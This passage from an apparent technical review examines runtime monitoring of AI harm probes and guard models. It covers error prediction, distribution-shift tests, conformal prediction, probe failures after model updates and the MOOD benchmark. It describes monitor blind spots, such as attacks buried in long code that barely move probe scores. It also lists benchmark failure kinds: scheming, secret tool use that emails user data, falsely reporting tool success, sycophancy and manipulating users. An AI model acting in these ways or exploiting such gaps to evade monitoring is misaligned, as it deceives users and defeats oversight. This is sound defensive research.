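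The overlap problem is probably milder for harm probes than for the network that confused cats and dogs. A probe reads the activations of a language model trained on an enormous range of text, so those activations can reflect differences that the probe's own training set did not require. Scale also helped in the image experiments, but a linear classifier trained directly on familiar and unfamiliar features still had an error of over 5% even with the largest model. The problem of irrelevant directions applies fully to probes, because an operator with 4,096 activations does not know which ones the next unfamiliar input will change.

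### Wrong decisions instead of unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues still want to detect inputs from other distributions, and they call for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from one. One of their experiments suggests a reason to predict errors instead. They took a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs. The same threshold accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from a dataset based on image captions, so it failed to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the classifier may have been right about many of those pairs, and accepting correct answers does no harm.

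Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that errors are the proper target. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = the true label of x}

On this view, an ideal monitor rejects every input the classifier gets wrong and none that it gets right, so replacing the classifier changes which inputs the monitor should reject. This definition also avoids having to decide where unfamiliarity begins. In one experiment, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as photographs were brightened in steps. There is no obvious step at which the photographs become unfamiliar, and a monitor that rejected all of them at the 80% step would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

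Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was easy because they knew the source of every image. They tested it with two network designs and 27 unfamiliar datasets, each mixed with familiar images. Nine datasets contained new kinds of object, nine contained altered versions of familiar images, and nine contained attacks designed to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many of the network's correct decisions.

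Detecting unfamiliar inputs works best for finding errors when the inputs are new kinds of object, because a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. This case doesn't arise for harm probes. Every request is either harmful or harmless, however strange, so a probe can still be right by luck or good generalisation. The altered images are a closer comparison, and for them even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs was a poor way to find errors.

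A comparison of six real monitors also gave different results depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting errors. Later work on monitoring neural networks has scored monitors on errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of where the inputs came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

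Changing the target can improve a monitor without changing its method. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor, which draws a box around the training features of each class, using only the training images that the network had classified correctly. This raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The result supports the decision to include only correctly detected coughs in the cough detector's reference set.

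### Training a second model on past mistakes

The monitors in those experiments had no examples of errors to learn from. A correctness model does. To build one, developers run the classifier on labelled inputs, record whether each decision was right, and train a second model to estimate

P(decision is correct | input, decision)

A second model estimates how likely the probe is to be right, and the operator defers when that estimate is low. The second model can learn patterns that distance and confidence miss. For example, it can learn that flags on programming questions with the word "kill" are usually wrong, even when those questions resemble the probe's training data and the probe's confidence is high.

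Mistakes can be hard to collect. A probe that is right on 99.5% of familiar prompts makes only ten mistakes in 2,000, and they may not resemble the ones it will make on live traffic. Developers could hold out each of their datasets in turn, train a probe on the others and record its mistakes on the held-out set. This would produce more mistakes, and on unfamiliar data, although the probes making them would differ slightly from the original.

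With two classes, predicting whether a classifier is correct is the same task as classifying the input. Flagging a request is correct if the request is harmful, and passing it is correct if it is harmless. A correctness model is therefore a second harm classifier that also takes the first one's decision as input. It can help only if it has something the first lacks, such as a stronger language model, different training data or a record of the first one's past behavior.

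### CorrectGuard

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft tested correctness models on guard models. They had in mind services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' requests, so the operator sees the guard model's decisions but has no labels for live traffic. They trained the correctness model on public labelled data and gave it only the text and the guard model's decision, not the guard model's activations or confidence.

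The three guard models were Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The researchers compared three kinds of correctness model:

- GPT-5.4, prompted with instructions and ten labelled examples of right and wrong decisions. In some versions, an automatic optimiser chose the examples or rewrote the instructions.
- A small neural network that reads a text embedding of 3,072 numbers together with the guard model's decision. A privacy-preserving version reduces each number to a single bit and adds noise.
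- Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-4-14B, fine-tuned to predict whether the decision is correct.

The data came from 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, attempts to extract information and harmless prompts, with at most 6,000 examples from each. The researchers trained each correctness model on 12 datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this for every dataset. Their baseline was to trust every decision, so its accuracy equals the guard model's. The table shows average accuracy over the 13 held-out datasets, using the GPT-5.4 version with optimised examples and the embedding network without the privacy step.

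| Guard model | Harmful inputs missed | Always trusting it | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4-14B | Embedding network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 59% | 58% | 82.5% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 46% | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 49% | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

GPT-5.4 with fixed instructions produced the largest gain, 25.8 points, with Granite Guardian. With the stronger guard models, the best gains were 11.2 and 13.6 points, and the embedding network gained only 3.0 and 1.2. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than always trusting either of these stronger guards. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. The GPT-5.4 version in the table improved accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets for Granite Guardian, but on only six for Qwen3Guard.

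The gains shrink mainly because there are fewer errors left to find. Each correctness model has roughly the same accuracy whichever guard model it checks, as one would expect of a second classifier, while the baseline rises. If the guard model is wrong on a share e of inputs, and the correctness model doubts a share r of its wrong decisions and a share f of its right ones, then

gain = e·r − (1 − e)·f

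With r = 70% and f = 10%, reversing the flagged decisions raises accuracy by about 24 points when the guard model is wrong on 42% of inputs, and by 15 points when it is wrong on 31%. At an error rate of 5%, accuracy falls by 6 points, because the correctness model flags more right decisions than wrong ones. Harm probes often have error rates that low on familiar traffic, so an operator should not reverse a probe's decisions based on a correctness model like this.

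Ranking decisions for deferral is a safer use, because a model can rank errors well even when they are rare. Phi-4 detected errors with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, and did no worse on GPT-OSS-Safeguard than on the much weaker Granite Guardian. The embedding network reached about 0.69 to 0.71. The probabilities were unreliable. On held-out datasets, even the best-calibrated model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 points. The prompted GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, so the researchers could not test it this way.

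The best correctness model for each guard model could keep between 24% and 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, by selecting those it rated most likely to be correct. Allowing 15% errors raised the share kept to between 38% and 52%. Without any ranking, the error rates were between 33% and 44%. The improvement is large, but an operator would still have to defer about two-thirds of inputs or more to reach a 10% error rate. The researchers also calculated these figures using the test data's labels, whereas an operator would have to choose the cut-off without labels. With the privacy-preserving version, the share kept at 10% errors fell to 14% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and below 2% for the other two guard models.

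These results show that a correctness model can predict errors on datasets it was not trained on. They are weaker evidence that a second model with low compute needs can predict a good classifier's errors. The most accurate correctness model was GPT-5.4, and an operator who can run GPT-5.4 on every request could use it to classify the requests directly. The test sets also contained far more attacks than live traffic does. The better GPT-5.4 versions did not improve Granite Guardian's performance on two datasets, one of which was OpenOrca, a set of ordinary harmless instructions.

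### Error predictors have a training distribution too

A correctness model learns where a classifier has failed before, but the classifier may fail in new ways on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a probe's recorded mistakes are nearly all false alarms on harmless questions that contain alarming words. A correctness model trained on them learns to rate flags as unreliable and passes as reliable. If attackers then hide instructions in emails, the correctness model has to extrapolate as much as the probe does. When the probe passes these emails, the correctness model will probably rate the passes as correct.

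Li and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to teach a classifier what unfamiliar inputs look like. They trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

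Two studies from 2026 measured how quickly error predictors deteriorate. Both concern uncertainty probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to predict whether its answer is correct. These probes predict the language model's errors rather than a harm probe's, but they are built much like a correctness model that reads activations would be.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes on data increasingly different from the test data, keeping the number of examples the same. Their measure reduces a curve like the error-coverage curve to one number, which is 1 if answers are rejected in the best possible order, 0 if the order is random, and negative if it is worse than random. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The answer-probability column uses the probability the language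 model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
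| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe did better than the answer probability on familiar data but worse after every shift. For longer answers, the probe's value fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, though the drop was smaller when another language model judged which answers were correct. Probes trained separately on each dataset still did well, so the activations still contained the information. But the relation between activations and correctness had changed, so a direction that indicated errors on one dataset did not indicate them on another.

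Some design choices made the probes work better on unfamiliar data. Averaging activations over the whole answer scored about the same as using only the last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but higher after a change of task (0.25 against 0.09). Middle layers had a similar advantage over the last layer. A developer who tested only on familiar data would see little reason to choose averaging or middle layers.

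The hybrid in the table gives the error-predicting probe less weight as inputs get further from the training data. Stacey and colleagues ranked each input's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training examples. The probe and the answer probability had equal weight for the nearest inputs, and the probe's weight fell to zero for inputs beyond the median distance. Under the larger shifts, the hybrid matched the answer probability exactly, so it succeeded because the probe had no weight. This works only when the answer probability is a good fallback. For long answers, the answer probability was no better than chance, and the hybrid did worse than the probe alone on familiar data.

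*From Signals to Transfer* compared 19 sets of features on seven datasets of short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows AUROC for three of them. The same-dataset figures are averages over several language models, and the others are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Features | Same dataset | Other dataset, same question type | Different question type |
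|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Last-token activations | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the question relative to the words the model has already written. It was among the best features on familiar data but performed close to chance on a different type of question. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two describe how much the activations vary between layers, and the third describes how uncertain the model was about its words. Internal variance performed worse than the lookback ratio on familiar data but hardly declined on the different type of question. It may be more stable because a probe with three inputs has few ways to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. The features ranked differently on another language model, and none was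 best everywhere.

The probes did less well on open-ended text. The researchers trained them on all seven datasets and applied them to individual factual claims in longer passages. Across eight subjects, such as films and cities, the internal-variance probe had an average AUROC of 0.681 for Qwen-3-8B, about the same as the 0.682 from the model's uncertainty about its words, a measure that needs no training.

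These more robust features may not suit a correctness model for a harm probe. A language model's uncertainty about its words is clearly related to whether its answer is true, but much less related to whether a separate classifier has misread a request. Liu and colleagues found that this uncertainty predicted a safety probe's errors less well than the probe's own score did. The method of comparison is easier to apply to harm probes. Developers can choose layers, features and training data by testing how well a correctness model finds the harm probe's mistakes on datasets that neither model was trained on.

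## The view that traffic should be tested as a whole

It is hard to tell from a single request's signal whether the request belongs to a new kind of traffic or is one of the occasional oddities that every service receives. Supporters of shift tests therefore compare a whole window of recent requests with a reference set. Suppose 5% of familiar requests score above 0.3. One such request means little, but 20 or more in the next 100 would happen by chance in only about one in ten million windows. The operator can see this immediately, while labels that reveal the probe's errors may take weeks to arrive.

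*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats the task as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the reference requests and the recent ones come from the same distribution, and the operator raises an alarm if the data make that implausible. The result applies to the recent requests as a whole and does not identify which of them are unfamiliar.

### Testing the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers, such as a probe's scores on reference requests and on recent ones. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference scores at or below s, and F_win(s) the same share for the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

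D = max over s of |F_win(s) − F_ref(s)|

| Set | Ten scores, in order |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Window | 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

Seven of the ten reference scores and two of the ten window scores are at or below 0.12, so the two fractions differ by 0.5, and no other value of s gives a larger gap. Two sets of ten scores from the same distribution differ by this much about 17% of the time, so this gap doesn't justify an alarm with a window this small. Between two sets of 100, the same gap would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

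Larger windows do not help much when the new traffic is rare. If a share m of requests comes from a new source and the rest are unchanged, the underlying gap is at most m. For example, a new kind of attack that makes up 4% of traffic can add at most 0.04 to D, even though two sets of 100 from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.12.

### Testing the activations

A test on scores cannot detect a shift that leaves the scores unchanged. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the activations instead, using a kernel k that measures how close two vectors are:

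k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

MMD² = (average k between reference requests) + (average k between window requests) − 2 × (average k between a reference and a window request)

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Operators usually set σ near the median distance between requests. If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and cancel. The probe from the running example, with w = (4, 0) and b = −2, shows how the two tests can differ:

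| Set | Activations | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Window | (0, 10) and (1, 10) | 0.12 and 0.88 |

The scores match exactly, so D is 0. With σ = 5, the average kernel value is 0.98 within each set and 0.13 between them, which makes MMD² about 1.69. A window identical to the reference set would give −0.02. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the operator pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. This test needs far more than two requests per set.

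Rabanser and colleagues accept that such blind spots are easy to construct but consider them very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause them. In their experiments on small images, the best detector ran a separate KS test on each of a classifier's ten outputs. A harm probe has only one output, so many more changes can cancel out. Misuse also involves people who are trying to avoid detection. In Google's tests for Gemini, attacks buried in very long code barely changed the score of the token-averaging probe.

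If only the proportion of harmful requests changes, the probe's scores are enough to detect the change. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.9% of traffic when 1% is harmful and 5.5% when 5% is harmful. MMD also has to compare every pair of requests, and it loses statistical power as the number of activations grows.

### A monitor for four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four classifiers that read text, none of which was a harm probe. Two were small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

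Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. The five kinds were paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, long conversations with harmful passages, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with a machine-optimised suffix. After each prompt, the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. This allows for the many chances a monitor has to raise a false alarm when it tests after every prompt.

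In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and stayed quiet on a matching stream with no shift. Every shifted stream eventually caused an alarm. The other runs failed because the alarm came too early or the matching stream also triggered one. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. Delays depended on both classifier and shift:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
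|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

Leong stresses that these results measure detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. Because the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have triggered the alarm very quickly, while one that scored the harmful prompts the same as harmless ones would not have triggered it at all. An alarm does not require harmful content either. The monitor raised alarms on the long conversations, even though the code kept only the first 1,000 characters of each and 200 of the 300 therefore contained only harmless text.

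The main experiment also replaced all the traffic at once. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the KS monitor needed at least 20% of inputs to be new before it detected 80% of shifts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, did better because it adds up small deviations over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the latest score's deviation from the reference mean, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.5, CUSUM took about 930 inputs to detect new traffic that made up 4% of the stream.

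Harmless but varied traffic can also trigger alarms. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a mixture of harmless instructions, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, even though Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. Setting the threshold on similarly mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every mixed stream in one run, but its false alarm rate hardly changed in another.

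In a smaller experiment, MMD on the classifiers' activations detected all 120 shifted streams at the first full window after each shift began. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard. Its speed cannot be compared with the KS monitor's, because the KS monitor also tested windows containing both old and new prompts.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

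Rabanser and colleagues note that real distributions change constantly and that many changes do no damage. They suggest training a second classifier to tell recent inputs from reference ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as recent. If the original classifier does badly on those, the shift is probably reducing its accuracy. For a harm probe, people would label a few dozen such requests after each alarm instead of a sample of all traffic.

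Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the error rate itself. Their method needs correct labels for at least some live inputs, though these may arrive late. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so repeated testing does not accumulate false alarms the way it otherwise would. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent windows.

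*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with an error estimator, a kind of correctness model. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then tracks the share of live inputs that the estimator scores above it. The estimator doesn't need to predict the size of each error accurately. On four tabular datasets, such as house prices and credit applications, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The chosen cut-offs still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually less than a quarter of the inputs they flagged were false positives.

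The method controls false alarms only if the share of inputs that the classifier handles well, but that the estimator marks as errors, does not rise in live use. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but it could fail badly for a harm probe. Suppose an estimator has learned that a probe's flags on security questions are usually wrong, and many real attackers then ask similar questions. The probe correctly flags them, but the estimator marks the flags as errors, and the operator gets an alarm about a probe that is working.

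### Conformal prediction and reweighting

After an alarm, the operator still has to decide what to do with each new request. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, and the system defers unless the set contains exactly one. Developers use n labelled calibration examples to construct the rule:

1. For each example, compute a = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the correct label).
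2. Choose an error rate ε, and let q be the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of a.
3. For a new request, include each label whose value of a would be at most q.

With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.3, a request with a score of 0.8 gets the set {harmful}, because 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is below q. A score of 0.5 gives an empty set, so the system defers.

In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of requests whose prediction set contains the correct label. It is at least 1 − ε on average if the calibration examples and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Coverage can be high on average but low for a rare class. If 1% of requests are harmful, the sets could omit the correct label for every harmful request and still have 99% coverage overall.

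A shift breaks exchangeability. When only the mix of inputs changes, developers can correct for it by weighting each calibration example by its probability density under the new traffic divided by its density under the old. If one kind of input becomes three times as common, each example of it counts three times as much. The new q is the smallest value for which the examples with a at or below q hold at least 1 − ε of the total weight, which includes a weight for the new request.

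Leong estimated these weights by training a logistic regression to distinguish old from new activations, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two sets perfectly, so every calibration example got a weight near zero, which the limit raised to 0.1. Because the weights were then all equal, they left q almost unchanged. The table shows coverage on paraphrased prompts, for a target of 90%.

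| Classifier | Before the shift | After, no weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

A regression can perfectly separate old examples from new ones without any shift when there are more activations than examples. Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's activations on ordinary prompts into 300 "old" and 200 "new" examples. The regression's training accuracy was 94%, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to guessing. An operator with 4,096 activations and a few hundred recent requests would face the same problem.

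Reducing the activations to their top 32 principal components made the weights informative again. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 components, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure coverage after this reduction for the other shifts.

These gains are weak evidence that the system became more useful. The weights affect only q, so they can raise coverage only by adding labels to the sets, and the system defers when a set contains both labels. Leong did not measure how often that happened. Also, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the change went beyond the shift in inputs that reweighting is designed to correct.

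### When the inputs do not change

Reweighting also fails under concept shift, when the correct answers change but the inputs do not. For a harm probe, this happens if people without authorisation start to send requests that only security staff used to send. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study this case with classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. They certify a confidence threshold if labelled data show that at most 10% of the answers above it are wrong. For n answers with E errors, the condition is

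P(Binomial(n, 0.1) ≤ E) ≤ γ

where γ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how close the true error rate is to the limit. With γ = 0.05 and a true error rate of 5%, an 80% chance of passing requires 179 labelled answers. Certifying 50 groups at once requires 450 answers for each, and if the true error rate is 9%, the requirement rises to 13,407.

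The controlled shifts used classifiers trained to sort CLINC's virtual-assistant questions by topic. Priye and colleagues first raised the share of questions outside the known topics to 30%, which reduced the accuracy of the accepted answers to 75.3%. They then left the questions unchanged and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. In the table, coverage is the share of questions answered.

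| Shift | Response | Accuracy of answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% outside known topics | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% outside known topics | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Errors added at 5% severity | New labels and a new threshold | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Errors added at 10% severity | New labels and a new threshold | Nothing certified | 0% |

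At 10% severity, the added errors probably used up the whole error allowance, and raising the confidence threshold could not remove them because they affected confident answers. No test on inputs, scores or activations could have detected this shift, since none of them changed. Even a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

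### Model updates

An update to the language model can change the activations even when the requests stay the same. The probe then scores activations from a model version it was not trained on. An update is easier to test for than a change in traffic, because the operator can run stored prompts through both versions and attribute any difference to the update.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes trained on two language models and measured their AUROC after twelve kinds of update to the models. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, caused large drops in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. Across all updates,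 the harm probe had a large drop in 36% of cases, and its median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan also tried to predict each drop before running the probe on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measurements such as the distance between the two classes' mean activations. Duan compared it with lookup tables of average past drops. The results table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual drops, where 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order exactly and 0 means the two orders are uncorrelated.

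| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The last gain, 0.026, missed the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance, so the evidence that predictions transfer to a new language model is weak. The predictor needs no labels from the updated model, but Duan trained it on drops measured with labels. It is most useful for deciding which probes to retest first. When only 30% of them could be retested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

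AUROC can miss a serious failure because it ignores the threshold. Suppose w·x + b is normally distributed across harmless prompts, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's value, AUROC stays the same, but the probe flags 9% of harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in harm probes. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates, keeping the prompts, probe and threshold fixed. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, yet none met Duan's criteria for a failing probe. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. A later Mistral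 update had the opposite effect, cutting recall from 73.8% to 36.5% with a similarly small change in AUROC.

An operator can check for such failures without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. The simplest check counts how many now exceed the threshold T. Shire and Kim also estimated the change in the false positive rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores before and after the update:

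ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ_after)/σ_after)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_before)/σ_before)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares four checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. Damage means that the actual false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
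|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated change in false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The KS test raised an alarm in nearly half of the undamaged cases because it responds to any change in the scores, including changes far from the threshold. The two checks that focus on the threshold caught almost as much damage with far fewer false alarms.

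The choice of measure also affects which repairs seem to work. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 failing cases tested, as judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved AUROC but often left the false positive rate wrong. In their first nine comparisons, one type of map left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 every time, and another type did so six times.

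Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases. It did not always restore recall, which was 35.1% after the first Mistral update, compared with 39.6% before it. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, so an operator whose users have changed since the prompts were collected needs new ones.

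## Do the signals find the inputs on which the monitor is wrong?

A trust signal for single requests is useful if it picks out the requests that the monitor gets wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. Distance from the training data helps guard models catch some kinds of harm missing from their training, but in direct tests of error detection, a classifier's own confidence often finds errors as well as distance does, or better. These tests used guard models, toxicity classifiers and image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about harm probes.

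### The MOOD benchmark

The broadest test on safety monitors is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built for guard models and detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Developers train commercial guard models on vast safety datasets, so few known failures are new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts came from hh-rlhf. A language model wrote replies with an assigned level of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each reply turned out to be. The training set excluded seven kinds of failure, which became the test sets:

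- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant answers a disguised harmful request, such as one written in a simple letter cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a software tool exists or worked. In one example the tool returns an error and the assistant announces that the user's playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for instance emailing the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime.
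- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans a harmful outcome.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user to do what it wants.

In the last three sets, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the replies are unfamiliar. To check that the failures were absent from training, the researchers used a language model to look for each set's defining property. The model found the property in at least 93% of every test set and usually in under 1% of the training conversations. The highest training figure was 7.8%, for controlling replies, and most of those matches were the model's mistakes.

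Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them. The researchers then measured recall on each kind of failure. To add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, they used a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard model's outputs were much smaller. If λ is 0.1 and the threshold for the sum is 7, the monitor flags a conversation at distance 60 only if the guard score exceeds 1, but at distance 100 any guard score above −3 is enough. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false positive rate. This rule uses no unfamiliar data, so it could not tune the monitor to the seven failures.

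The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + distance | Guard + distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
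| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard model, 29.5% for five guard models, 38.1% for the guard model with distance, and 39.2% with distance and perplexity. The guard model alone missed 68.7% of the unseen failures, and adding distance reduced its misses by about a tenth overall and by about a third for jailbreaks.

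The gain depends on how many false alarms the operator allows. Distance raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. The strictest threshold depends on about 11 safe conversations, so chance may account for some of this variation.

### Where distance helped

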